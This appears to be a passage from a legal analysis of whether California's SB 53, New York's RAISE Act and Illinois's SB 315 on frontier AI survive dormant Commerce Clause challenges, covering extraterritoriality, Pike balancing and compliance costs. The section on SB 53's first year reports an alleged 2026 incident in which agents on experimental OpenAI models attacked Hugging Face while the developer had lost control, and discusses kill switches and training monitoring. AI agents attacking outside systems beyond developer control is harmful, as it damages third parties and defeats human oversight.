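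If California made all seven companies wait 90 days, the discrimination claim would disappear. The act would then delay more models than the original version, and a challenger would have to attack it for its burden on the rest of the country or its reach into other states.

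## Whether the laws govern conduct in other states

A state law that treats every developer alike can still be challenged for regulating conduct in other states. Suppose a laboratory has all its staff and computers in Texas and sells access to its model in New York. New York's RAISE Act covers the laboratory, but its employees will do nearly all of the required work in Texas, so its lawyers could object that New York is regulating conduct there. Whether the objection would succeed depends on a line of Supreme Court cases that the justices reinterpreted in 2023, and on a few words in each statute.

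### From milk prices to takeover bids

New York once set a minimum price that dealers had to pay the state's dairy farmers. It also barred dealers from selling milk from elsewhere unless the farmers there had received the same price. After a dealer bought cheaper milk in Vermont, the Supreme Court held in *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935) that New York had "no power to project its legislation" into Vermont by regulating the price paid there.

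*Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) concerned takeover bids, in which a buyer offers to buy a company's shares directly from its shareholders. Illinois regulated bids for any company that met two of three conditions: it had its main offices in Illinois, was organised under Illinois law, or had at least 10 percent of its capital represented there. The state could therefore regulate a bid that affected no Illinois shareholders. A plurality of the justices thought this reach made the law invalid, but the majority struck it down only because it failed the *Pike* test. Five years later, in *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America*, the Court upheld an Indiana takeover law, noting that every application of it would affect a substantial number of Indiana residents.

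In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Court struck down a Connecticut law that required out-of-state brewers to affirm that their prices in Connecticut were no higher than in neighbouring states. The opinion stated broadly that a state may not pass a law with the "practical effect" of controlling conduct beyond its borders. Challengers later used that phrase against many laws unrelated to prices.

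Read literally, the rule against state laws that govern conduct in other states would invalidate a great deal of ordinary regulation. Goldsmith and Volokh's *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* points out that any firm doing business in several states must learn and obey each state's tort, tax, health and privacy laws, and that courts have widely accepted this.

### What *Ross* left of the rule

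The justices in *Ross* read the milk, liquor and beer cases as being about protectionism, so a developer can't win merely by showing that California's requirements change what it does in other states.

*Edgar* was harder to explain in this way, because Illinois had not obviously been protecting local businesses from outside competitors. In a footnote, Justice Gorsuch distinguished the Illinois takeover law as one that "directly regulated out-of-state transactions by those with no connection to the State". He also questioned whether *Edgar* was really about the dormant Commerce Clause rather than the "horizontal separation of powers", meaning the limits the Constitution's structure places on one state's authority over matters that belong to another.

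Lawyers disagree about how much the footnote preserves. Goldsmith and Volokh think *Ross* left no separate rule on extraterritoriality within the dormant Commerce Clause. Badger (2025), in *The Gadfly of the Dormant Commerce Clause*, found that lower courts had kept a narrower version of the rule and ask whether a law "directly" regulates commerce wholly outside the state. Marley Jones, whom Badger discusses, argues that the rule now covers only laws that fix prices or tie them to prices elsewhere.

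None of the three state laws regulates prices, so on Jones's reading a frontier AI developer has no extraterritoriality claim under the dormant Commerce Clause. On the reading Badger describes, a developer can argue that SB 53 directly regulates conduct wholly outside California, such as guarding model weights in Texas.

A developer could also rely on the Due Process Clause, regardless of how much of the Commerce Clause rule survives. In *Allstate Insurance Co. v. Hague* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a state may apply its own law only if it has significant contacts with the parties or events, so that doing so is neither arbitrary nor unfair. Most frontier developers have offices, customers or both in California, New York and Illinois, so this limit would protect very few of them.

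### Minnesota's drug-price law

The most important appellate decision against a state since *Ross* concerns generic drugs. In 2023, Minnesota barred manufacturers from imposing excessive price increases on generic or off-patent drugs sold, dispensed or delivered to consumers in the state. An increase counted as excessive if it exceeded a set percentage of the wholesale price or $30 for a 30-day supply.

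Drug manufacturers usually sell in bulk, under nationwide contracts, to wholesalers who resell the drugs, and the manufacturers don't control where a particular box ends up. The Association for Accessible Medicines, a trade group for generic manufacturers, sued over Minnesota's law. Neither its manufacturers nor the three largest wholesalers were Minnesota companies. Minnesota conceded that the law would penalise a Colorado manufacturer that charged a New Jersey distributor too much if the drugs later reached Minnesota.

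That concession was very damaging. In June 2025, the Eighth Circuit's *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025) upheld a preliminary injunction against the law. The court reasoned that *Ross* had not overturned *Baldwin* or *Healy*, and that Minnesota was controlling the price of sales between companies in other states. It rejected Minnesota's argument that *Ross* had created a presumption in favour of any law that doesn't discriminate, and compared the law to the takeover statute in *Edgar*.

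The injunction applied only to sales outside Minnesota, according to Justia's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison*. On August 1, 2025, the Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the case in a two-sentence order that gave no reasons (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause*, 2025). That November, the trial court entered final judgment on terms both sides had agreed to (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison*, 2025), so the case ended without a Supreme Court ruling.

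In 2018, before *Ross*, the Fourth Circuit struck down a Maryland law against price gouging. The trade group that had challenged it later challenged a nearly identical Illinois law, but a federal district court refused to block that law in September 2025, finding that it probably did not break the extraterritoriality rule (Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices*). The trade group appealed to the Seventh Circuit, and the two sides were still filing papers in July 2026 (Georgetown Law's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul*).

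The arguments in that appeal closely resemble those developers and states would make about AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul* (2026) objects that Illinois restricts a sale between two out-of-state companies because someone might later resell the drug there. The Illinois Attorney General's *Brief of Defendant-Appellee* (2026) replies that the law applies only to drugs "ultimately sold in Illinois", and that a ruling for the manufacturers would reward companies for keeping their offices out of a state while profiting from its residents.

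A developer could try to extend *Ellison* to the AI laws, but the decision relies heavily on price. The Eighth Circuit referred repeatedly to the "specific" effect of controlling prices, and SB 53 doesn't set the terms of any sale. None of the three states with frontier AI laws is in the Eighth Circuit, so courts in those states need not follow the decision.

#### Indiana's e-cigarette rules

Illinois has more reason to worry about an older decision from its own federal appeals court. In *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), the Seventh Circuit struck down Indiana security and sanitation rules for factories that made e-cigarette liquid, which applied whether a factory was "located inside or outside Indiana". The judges objected that Indiana was directly regulating factories in other states. They also suspected that some provisions were meant to give one Indiana security company a monopoly.

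Illinois's SB 315 raises a similar concern for frontier AI. It requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a plan for protecting its model weights, which may be stored in a Texas data centre, and an auditor must then check whether the developer complied. Indiana also regulated the security of out-of-state factories, but in more detail, whereas Illinois lets each developer choose its own protections.

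The attorney general's brief distinguishes *Legato Vapors* partly on the ground that Illinois's drug law depends on a sale in Illinois and doesn't regulate practices at out-of-state factories. That is a good argument for the drug law, but the attorney general's office also enforces SB 315 and could not defend it as easily on that ground. The brief also argues, more broadly, that after *Ross* the Seventh Circuit shouldn't read its earlier cases to bar laws that have no discriminatory purpose. If the court accepts this, *Legato Vapors* will probably not threaten SB 315.

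### Locating users and locating training

Courts have faced a similar problem with websites, which people in every state can open. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal court in New York struck down a state ban on using the internet to send minors certain sexual material. The judge assumed that people who put something online could not keep it out of any particular state, so people in other states would have to obey New York's law to avoid prosecution. New York had therefore "projected its law into other states". The judge also found the burden on commerce extreme because the law affected internet users everywhere.

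Goldsmith and Volokh answer that the technology has changed. Websites now routinely work out where their visitors are, and use the information for advertising, fraud detection and price discrimination as well as legal compliance. An online business can therefore adapt to each state's rules much as a shop or manufacturer does. Goldsmith and Volokh add the condition that the law should offer a defence to a company that makes reasonable efforts to keep forbidden content out of the state.

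*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) has strengthened this answer. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring websites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors to check that visitors are adults. If Texas can make websites based anywhere check the ages of its residents, it is hard to argue that the internet has no borders. But the Court decided the case under the First Amendment and did not rule on the Commerce Clause, so the decision supports the factual premise of Goldsmith and Volokh's argument more than the legal one.

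The argument works well for AI rules about what users see, since a chatbot company can show a disclosure only to people in Utah. But it works badly for rules on training or testing, because a company that learns a customer is in Buffalo can't go back and test the model differently for Buffalo.

Locating users does let a developer stop serving a state. In *Ross*, the Court said that pork producers could meet California's standard for all their pigs, separate their Californian supply or stop selling in California. A frontier developer can meet New York's standard everywhere or block New York customers, but it can't sensibly run a separate safety programme for New York alone. Goldsmith and Volokh would reply that the Constitution doesn't protect a company's preferred way of organising its business. That reply is stronger against a company that merely finds a single national model convenient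 than against one that couldn't afford to train two.

### The territorial words in each statute

A state can limit these problems by including a territorial hook in its law, which is language that ties the regulated company or model to the state. The three legislatures handled this quite differently.

California's SB 53 doesn't require a model to be available in California or its developer to have an office there. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the definition of a frontier developer covers any qualifying "person", wherever that person is. The duty to post notices about whistleblower rights applies to "any workplace maintained by the frontier developer", which, read literally, would include a data centre in Indiana. The nearest thing to a territorial limit is that California's agencies receive the reports and California's courts hear the cases.

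**New York.** The RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, still applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", according to the State Senate's text. A separate section uses similar wording for registration. MultiState suggested that this limit could help the act survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause.

**Illinois.** The engrossed text of SB 315, the official copy of the bill as one chamber passed it, requires a large developer to register before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State". The sections on safety frameworks, release reports, audits and incidents contain no territorial wording.

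New York's jurisdictional hook is useful but very wide. The words "in part" mean that a few engineers working on a model in Manhattan could bring it within the act, even if the company trains it in Texas. The hook also depends on the model's link to New York, so once a model is available there, the developer's duties extend to work its staff did elsewhere. The hook does exclude a model with no link to New York. A Texas laboratory could use an unreleased model within its Texas offices without sending New York any summary of the risks, whereas SB 53's wording covers that model.

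Minnesota lost in *Ellison* even though its law covered only drugs that reached consumers in the state, so limiting a law to products that enter the state may not be enough to save it. New York's limit still gives it a much better answer to *Edgar* than Illinois had in 1982, because New York can point to a product in the state in every case.

### The presumption against reaching outside the state

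A court could read SB 53 as governing only events in California, even though its definition has no geographic limit. State courts generally presume that a legislature meant its statutes to govern only events inside the state unless it clearly showed otherwise. This is a rule about interpreting statutes, so a court can apply it without deciding whether a broader law would be constitutional.

The California Supreme Court applied the presumption in *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp.* (2011). Oracle had classified some instructors as ineligible for overtime pay. They lived in Arizona and Colorado and worked mainly outside California. The court held that California's overtime law covered the full days they worked in California, but it refused to apply the state's unfair competition law to overtime worked in other states. Oracle might have adopted its pay policy at its headquarters, then in California,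 but the court held that the unlawful act was failing to pay the instructors.

New York and Illinois have similar rules. In *Global Reinsurance Corp. v. Equitas Ltd.* (2012), New York's highest court declined to apply the state's antitrust law to an alleged conspiracy in the London reinsurance market. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Avery v. State Farm* (2005) that the state's consumer fraud law covers a transaction only if its circumstances occur "primarily and substantially" in Illinois.

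A California court would probably apply the presumption to excuse a developer with no offices, staff or customers in the state. The legislature's findings refer to benefits for Californians, and nothing in SB 53 clearly shows an intent to regulate companies that have no dealings with them. The requirement that courts interpret the act liberally supports the opposite reading, but it is boilerplate and does not mention territory. SB 53 also provides that if a court finds one "application" of the act invalid, the others remain in force, so a successful challenge by an outside company would not exempt OpenAI or Google.

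The presumption protects developers less in New York. The legislature there clearly expected to regulate out-of-state companies, since it asked each large developer for the address of its principal place of business as well as its New York offices. A New York court would have little room to hold that the law covers only local companies.

### Four developers

The table below shows the strength of an extraterritoriality objection in four situations. In each one, the company has trained a model above the 10^26 threshold and earns more than $500 million a year. "Weak" means a court would probably reject the objection, and "strong" means the company would probably avoid liability, either under the Constitution or through a narrow reading of the statute.

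| Developer | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco laboratory that trains in Texas and sells nationwide | Weak | Weak to moderate | Moderate |
| Texas laboratory that sells in New York | Strong if it has no Californian customers, otherwise moderate | Weak to moderate | Strong if it has no Illinois customers, otherwise moderate |
| Washington State developer whose open-weight model others deploy in New York | Moderate | Moderate to strong | Moderate to strong |
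| Foreign developer | Strong if it has no Californian customers, otherwise moderate | Moderate if it sells in New York; outside the act if its model has no link to the state | Strong if it has no Illinois customers, otherwise moderate |

#### A San Francisco laboratory that trains in Texas

SB 53 mostly regulates documents that staff in San Francisco write and decisions they make. A state clearly has authority over work that a local company's employees do in local offices, so the objection that the law governs conduct in other states fails for most of SB 53.

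The protection of model weights is the exception, because the chips and the guards are in Texas. If the company promised strict controls in its framework and then neglected them at the Texas site, it could cite *Sullivan* and argue that the breach happened in Texas, whatever its executives had decided in San Francisco. California would reply that it was holding a Californian company to a promise published from California. States also have some power over their own residents' conduct elsewhere. In *Skiriotes v. Florida* (1941), the Supreme Court let Florida punish a citizen for collecting sponges with banned diving equipment, even assuming he was outside the state's waters. That case involved the open sea, whereas Texas has its own authority over its data centres. But SB 53 doesn't require anything that Texas forbids, so California would probably win here too.

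New York's law covers the same laboratory because it sells its model in New York. The regulated work takes place in California and Texas, and only the filing and sales take place in New York. The objection that the law governs conduct in other states is therefore about as strong as it would be for a laboratory based in Texas.

The same is true of Illinois, which faces two further difficulties. SB 315's main duties are not tied to the state, and *Legato Vapors* is precedent in the federal circuit that includes Illinois. Auditors may need to inspect a company's security in Texas to decide whether it kept its promises, and such an inspection would resemble Indiana's factory rules more than a duty to publish a document does.

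#### A Texas laboratory that sells in New York

Here New York regulates a company with no staff in the state. Its employees in Texas assess the risks, write the framework and respond to incidents. They publish the results on the company's website and send some reports to New York's financial regulator.

New York's best argument is that its law is a condition on entering its market, like Proposition 12, California's pork law. The company chose to sell in New York and can stop by blocking customers there. The law also protects people who are using the model, whereas the Illinois law in *Edgar* could have applied even if the company had no Illinois shareholders. The company would answer that Proposition 12 regulated the meat that Californians bought, while the RAISE Act regulates how a Texas company supervises its own staff. This is a fair distinction, but the duties relate to the safety of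 the model being sold, and Proposition 12 also depended on how farmers in other states treated their pigs. The company's objection would be much stronger if New York tried to punish a breach of the framework that involved only work for customers elsewhere.

If the laboratory also sells in California, SB 53 raises much the same question. If the laboratory refuses Californian customers and has no office there, the act's wording would still cover it, and the objection would be very strong. California would then be regulating a company that had nothing to do with the state, as Illinois was in *Edgar*. A court would probably apply the presumption and avoid the constitutional question. Illinois could not demand registration from a company that stayed out of the state, and a judge would probably read the rest of SB 315 in the same way.

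#### A Washington developer with an open-weight model

Suppose a company in Seattle releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and change, and a business in Albany runs it for its own customers. New York's act imposes duties only on the Seattle company. The Albany business has none because, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, businesses that only host models or build applications on top of them are not frontier developers.

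The act's wording probably covers the developer in two ways. "Deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing the weights on a website that New Yorkers can use is probably deployment in New York. The act also applies to models "operating" in the state, without specifying who must operate them. Blocking downloads from New York might not help the developer avoid the act, because someone in Ohio could pass a copy to a New Yorker.

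Publishing a model's weights is much closer to *Ellison* than selling an ordinary AI subscription is. The drug makers sold to national wholesalers and could not control where the drugs went, and a developer loses control of its weights once it publishes them. It can't leave New York's market the way *Ross* assumed pork producers could leave California's. New York could reduce the problem by covering only developers that make their models available in the state themselves, which is how Davis Wright Tremaine describes the law's scope. The registration section is already narrower than the rest of the act, because it applies when a large developer itself develops, deploys or operates a model in New York.

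New York's act doesn't require the developer to recall the weights or monitor every copy, and its duties are even lighter for a developer below the revenue threshold. Because the duties are modest, a judge who thought the act's reach excessive might still hesitate to strike them down.

The text of SB 53 covers the Seattle company because the law requires no connection to California, and Californians can download the weights as easily as New Yorkers can. The objection is slightly weaker in California if the company has an office there, as Microsoft and Amazon do. In Illinois, the company could make the same argument about losing control of its weights, with some added support from *Legato Vapors*.

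#### A foreign developer

A company that develops its model in Seoul or Paris and sells it in New York is in much the same position as the Texas laboratory. All three statutes count annual gross revenue without restricting it to American sales, so a company could qualify as a "large" developer on its Korean revenue alone.

A foreign company would have a slightly stronger case, because courts examine state burdens on foreign trade more strictly than burdens on trade between states. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down local taxes on Japanese shipping containers partly because they kept the federal government from speaking with "one voice" on foreign commerce. A company could argue that the federal government should likewise set the safety rules for foreign AI laboratories. But the taxes in *Japan Line* exposed containers to double taxation, while a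 duty to publish a report doesn't stop a company from also following its own country's rules.

If a foreign company has no American customers, New York's act applies only if its model is developed, deployed or operating in the state, perhaps because a New York business has downloaded the weights. California's wording has no such limit, but the presumption against extraterritoriality and the Due Process Clause would both protect the company, and a California court would have trouble obtaining jurisdiction over it. Even a valid penalty might be impossible to collect from a laboratory with no American office or assets, so all three laws are much harder to enforce abroad than in Texas.

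## What the laws cost the rest of the country

A state law can treat every developer alike and stay within the state's territorial reach, yet still impose burdens on people in other states that outweigh its benefits. Courts use *Pike* balancing to evaluate that complaint. The Supreme Court kept the test in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, but the split among the justices made it hard to apply.

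### The votes on *Pike* balancing

A challenger who relies on *Pike* must first show that a law substantially burdens interstate commerce. If the challenger does, the court weighs that burden against the law's "putative local benefits". It may also consider whether the state could have protected the same interest with less effect on other states.

In *Ross*, the justices disagreed about whether the pork producers had alleged a substantial burden, and about whether judges could weigh it against the benefits of Proposition 12:

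| Justices | Substantial burden alleged? | Can judges do the weighing? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes, in general |
| Barrett | Yes | Not for Proposition 12 |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

Five justices thought the burden was substantial, and six thought judges could do this kind of weighing, but only four held both views, so the producers lost.

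Borrowing an image from Justice Scalia, Gorsuch compared weighing farmers' costs against moral benefits to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. On the question of burden, he, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan relied on *Exxon*, the Maryland petrol station case. They reasoned that other farmers could take over the business of any who chose not to comply, so the harm to interstate commerce was only speculative.

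Roberts answered that the producers had described more than compliance costs. One of his examples was *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), about an Illinois law requiring a particular type of mudguard on trucks. The mudguards cost $30 or more per vehicle, but changing them could take two to four hours for a truck arriving from a state with a different standard. The Court considered both the price and the delay, and refused to enforce the law.

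This distinction helps critics of the AI laws, who worry more about delayed or altered models than about the salaries of compliance staff. Justice Barrett might also be open to their argument. She would have let the pork producers' case proceed if a court could have weighed the law's burdens against its benefits, which is easier when the benefit is safety. A challenger to SB 53 could therefore get further than the pork producers did, but it would have to allege a burden as pervasive as rebuilding barns across the country and show that it clearly exceeded the value of preventing mass deaths.

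The majority opinion makes that harder. The majority treated *Pike* mainly as a tool against hidden protectionism and state interference with trucks and trains, and placed the pork case well outside those uses. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Big Business Loses Dormant Commerce Clause as Tool Against States* concluded that this could only make challenges to neutral laws, which were already unlikely to succeed, harder to win.

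Gorsuch also cited the equality of the states in rejecting the producers' argument. He reasoned that if courts treated a law as a heavy burden merely because companies couldn't afford to leave the California market, voters in small states would have more power to regulate than voters in large ones. Frazier uses the same principle to argue that California has too much power. Kavanaugh objected that California was imposing its moral preferences on other states, and asked what would happen if a state banned goods made by workers paid less than $20 an hour. Only two other justices joined Gorsuch on the equality of the states, and Kavanaugh wrote alone, so neither view binds lower courts.

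### The California effect

The burden on Ohio depends on how far California's rule spreads. David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, named this spread the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. Other legislatures may copy the rule, as when twelve eastern states asked in 1994 to adopt California's car emission standards, or companies may follow it everywhere because that is cheaper than making two versions of a product. For example, California requires warnings on products containing chemicals known to cause cancer, and shoppers in other states see the warnings too because labeling everything can be cheaper than sorting goods by destination.

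Anu Bradford set out the conditions for this second kind of spread in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), a book about European regulation. Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, applied her five conditions to AI rules that California might pass. SB 53 meets some of them better than others:

- The market must be too valuable to abandon. Few developers would give up their Californian customers to avoid writing reports.
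- The state must be able to detect and punish violations. California is weaker here. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complained that the law offers no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.
- The state must want strict rules. SB 53 is stricter than the law in most states, but it is far milder than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.
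- Companies must be unable to escape by moving. A developer can move its head office but not its Californian customers.
- The product must be hard to divide, so that one version for every market costs less than two.

The last condition matters most for AI. Josephson estimated only about a 20 percent chance that a rule based on training computation would spread. He thought the public had little desire for such rules, and that a developer could "fork" a model late in training by saving a partly trained copy and finishing it in two different ways.

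SB 53 uses training computation to decide which models it covers, yet it has spread beyond California. The forecast was about rules that require safety features in the model, whereas SB 53 mostly requires documents, and a company has no reason to write different versions for different states. The law also spread in large part because legislatures in New York and Illinois chose to copy California.

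### Which stages can differ by state

A developer can adapt some stages of its work to a single state much more easily than other stages. The third column draws on the duties listed in Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*.

| Stage | Could it differ for one state? | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Not at a reasonable cost | Nothing about data or methods, but the framework must cover the security of unreleased weights |
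| Later tuning | Yes, but the company must test and maintain two versions | A new report if it releases a substantially modified version |
| Safety testing | Only if the model itself differs | Large developers follow their own frameworks and summarise the results |
| Published documents | Not in practice | A framework and release reports on the company's website |
| Release | Yes for a model the company hosts, no for open weights | A report at or before release, but no approval |

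A developer could train a model for several months, copy it, and spend the last few weeks producing a Californian version, which weakens the claim that it can't divide its training at all. It would then have to test, secure and maintain two models, so it would do this only if a state demanded something that customers elsewhere strongly disliked.

Developers can vary the tuning after the main training run by state more easily than they can split the run itself. They can also add a filter or notice for users in one state without changing the model's weights. But under SB 53, a separate California version could need its own release report, which would mean more paperwork.

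Safety testing and documents are hard to divide by state, but sharing them across states costs almost nothing. Once a company has tested a model for biological risks and written up the results, it doesn't need to repeat the work for Ohio. Because the work is hard to divide, California's rule spreads across the country, but companies don't have to pay for the same work fifty times. A rule on training data would be both hard to divide and expensive, because it would change the model that everyone receives.

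### What the cost estimates measure

The largest number in the debate comes from CCIA, which estimated that the federal government would be about $600 billion better off by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue. CCIA's economist, Trevor Wagener, started with a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise US output by 1.5 percent by 2035. He worked out the extra output for each year and multiplied it by 17.3 percent, the share of output that the federal government usually collects.

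The Penn Wharton forecast estimates the effect of AI, not of preemption. Wagener's calculation therefore attributes to preemption all the growth expected from AI, as if a country with state AI laws would get none of it. If state laws held back a tenth of that growth, the same method would give about $56 billion. Wagener doesn't estimate the actual fraction.

The other $39 billion comes from lower prices from federal contractors. CCIA's own research found that AI tools make workers 15 percent more productive. Wagener assumed that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 percent, multiplied the two figures to get a 3 percent gain, and applied it to $1.3 trillion of professional services. He gives no source for the 20 percent.

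Wagener's first estimate for CCIA, six months earlier, put the total savings at up to $269 billion. In the later version, expected tax revenue rose from $204 billion to $561 billion, mainly because he switched to a different growth forecast, while savings on contracts fell from $65 billion to $39 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the later figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

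Both estimates also cover all kinds of state AI laws. CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025, using a list last updated on July 10, before any governor had signed one of the three frontier laws.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also has a national estimate, which it extrapolated from a study of Colorado's SB-205, according to the Chamber's Jordan Crenshaw. The study projected that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030. SB-205 targeted discrimination by algorithms, and the state has since rewritten it. The estimate is weak evidence about the effects of a law that requires a handful of large developers to publish safety plans.

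Neither group has estimated the cost of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. As a rough illustration, a developer that hired 50 people at $500,000 a year each to comply with all three laws would spend $25 million a year. That would be a real burden for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, at about 5 percent of its revenue. But Anthropic has committed to spending about $11 billion a year with Amazon alone, and $25 million is about 0.2 percent of that.

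The true added cost is probably smaller, because companies were already doing much of the work. Twenty leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, according to CSIS, and those commitments also centre on safety frameworks. Developers that sell in Europe face rules that cover more models and more kinds of harm than any state law. Some of the cost that critics attribute to California therefore comes from selling in Europe or from commitments that companies made voluntarily.

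CCIA warned that letting private parties sue in one state could freeze a whole category of AI tools. SB 53 doesn't let private parties sue over its safety duties, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The free-market Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* credited the law with leaving companies room to experiment, because it relies on disclosure rather than technical requirements or approval before release.

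The European privacy study that Perault and Ramaswamy cite isn't a good guide to these costs, because Europe's law also applies to small businesses that handle personal data. The study is better evidence against a state law that regulates every business using AI.

### SB 53's first year

SB 53's record is hard to judge from outside because the incident reports are confidential. They go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The office will begin publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027.

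The best-known incident of 2026 did not have to be reported. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told the company days later.

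*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. When a developer loses control of a model, the law requires a report only if someone dies or is injured. This is much narrower than people had been led to expect. When Newsom signed the law, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave cyberattacks as an example of what companies would have to report. The same article quoted the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complaining that the law made developers prepare for "hypothetical risks". The July 2026 attack weakened that complaint.

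California sued OpenAI on November 16. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision, both much older than SB 53. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely (Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

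Such an order could affect people in Ohio more than SB 53 has, because a judge in San Francisco would be supervising how OpenAI develops the models it sells everywhere. California can influence AI models sold nationwide without a frontier AI law, so SB 53's burden on other states is only what it adds to the effects of California's general laws.

Officials in other states want more information than SB 53 has produced. Pennsylvania has no frontier AI law, but its attorney general joined a coalition pressing OpenAI about the attack, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

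The clearest restrictions on frontier models in 2026 came from Anthropic and the federal government rather than from state laws. In April, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities. In June, according to CSIS, the federal government issued an export control directive blocking non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. SB 53 might have encouraged Anthropic's caution in April because it makes a company's safety commitments enforceable, but Anthropic already had a safety policy and its own reasons to be careful.

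Complying with SB 53 may soon cost more. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A large developer may support such a rule because it can afford the monitoring more easily than smaller rivals can, but the request is still evidence that OpenAI doesn't find SB 53 very burdensome.

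On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes by mid-November. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that he wanted them to propose outside evaluators, independent checks on safety frameworks, wider incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies. CSIS had found in June that support for kill switches had faded. Outside evaluators would cost money but leave the model unchanged. A kill switch could affect systems that serve customers in every state, so it would go further than anything in the three current laws.

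Even the present requirements are partly unsettled. More than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, treated basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how the state should sort incident reports.

### Similarity and conflict among the three laws

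The three AI laws differ but do not conflict, because a developer can comply with all of them at once by following the strictest version of each duty. In *Bibb*, by contrast, a truck could need new mudguards when it crossed into Illinois.

New York and Illinois copied most of California's duties. Their additions are mostly extra work, such as faster incident reports, registration and, in Illinois, an annual audit, which is probably the most expensive. But a company that uses one safety framework everywhere needs only one auditor to check it, and customers in every state get whatever assurance the audit provides.

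The next laws may also be similar. According to CSIS, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share the same core requirements of published frameworks, risk assessment and risk reduction, although Michigan's would also require outside evaluation.

The stronger objection to a patchwork of state laws is that requirements accumulate. If California adds a kill switch requirement and New York's new office requires more reports, a developer that sells nationwide has to do both. Ohio can't reduce the total by passing a looser law, because the stricter ones still apply. The three laws are compatible today and the burden is small, but it could grow.

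### Benefits that also spread

The benefits of these laws reach other states as easily as the costs do. Anyone in Ohio can read the safety framework that OpenAI publishes to comply with SB 53 and, from 2028, Illinois audit summaries. An Ohio hospital can use either when choosing a supplier. Singer, Bateman and colleagues see SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policies, including federal ones.

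These benefits are modest so far. Companies write their own standards, and nobody outside California's government can read the incident reports. Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. But calling the law both too weak to make anyone safer and too burdensome for the national economy would be inconsistent.

A court might not fully count SB 53's benefits to other states. *Pike* compares a law's burden on interstate commerce with its *local* benefits. Read literally, that test would count SB 53's burden on the whole country but only the safety it brings to Californians, which could help a challenger. But preventing even one incident that kills dozens of Californians would be a large local benefit, and the burden so far looks small.

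### Open-weight developers and higher prices

Perault and Ramaswamy are right that developers of downloadable models can't leave one state's market. These developers' situation is the closest AI parallel to Roberts's concern in *Ross* that farmers who didn't want to sell in California would have to follow its rules.

But SB 53 places little burden on open-weight developers, even though they can't avoid it, because it mostly requires them to produce documents rather than control what others do with copies of their models. CCIA argued that the law should have said explicitly that a developer isn't responsible for models that others have substantially modified, which would be a sensible clarification. The problem would become serious if a state required recalls, continuous monitoring or a working kill switch, since a developer can't switch off a copy on somebody else's computer.

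Who pays for a state's law depends on whether companies can pass on their costs. In *Ross*, the producers conceded that they could pass on at least some of the cost of Proposition 12. Gorsuch and the three justices who joined that part of his opinion thought costs to Californians didn't count, since Californians had voted for the law. They also found no plausible claim that shoppers elsewhere would have to pay for a farming method they didn't care about. Kavanaugh disagreed and expected pork prices to rise nationwide.

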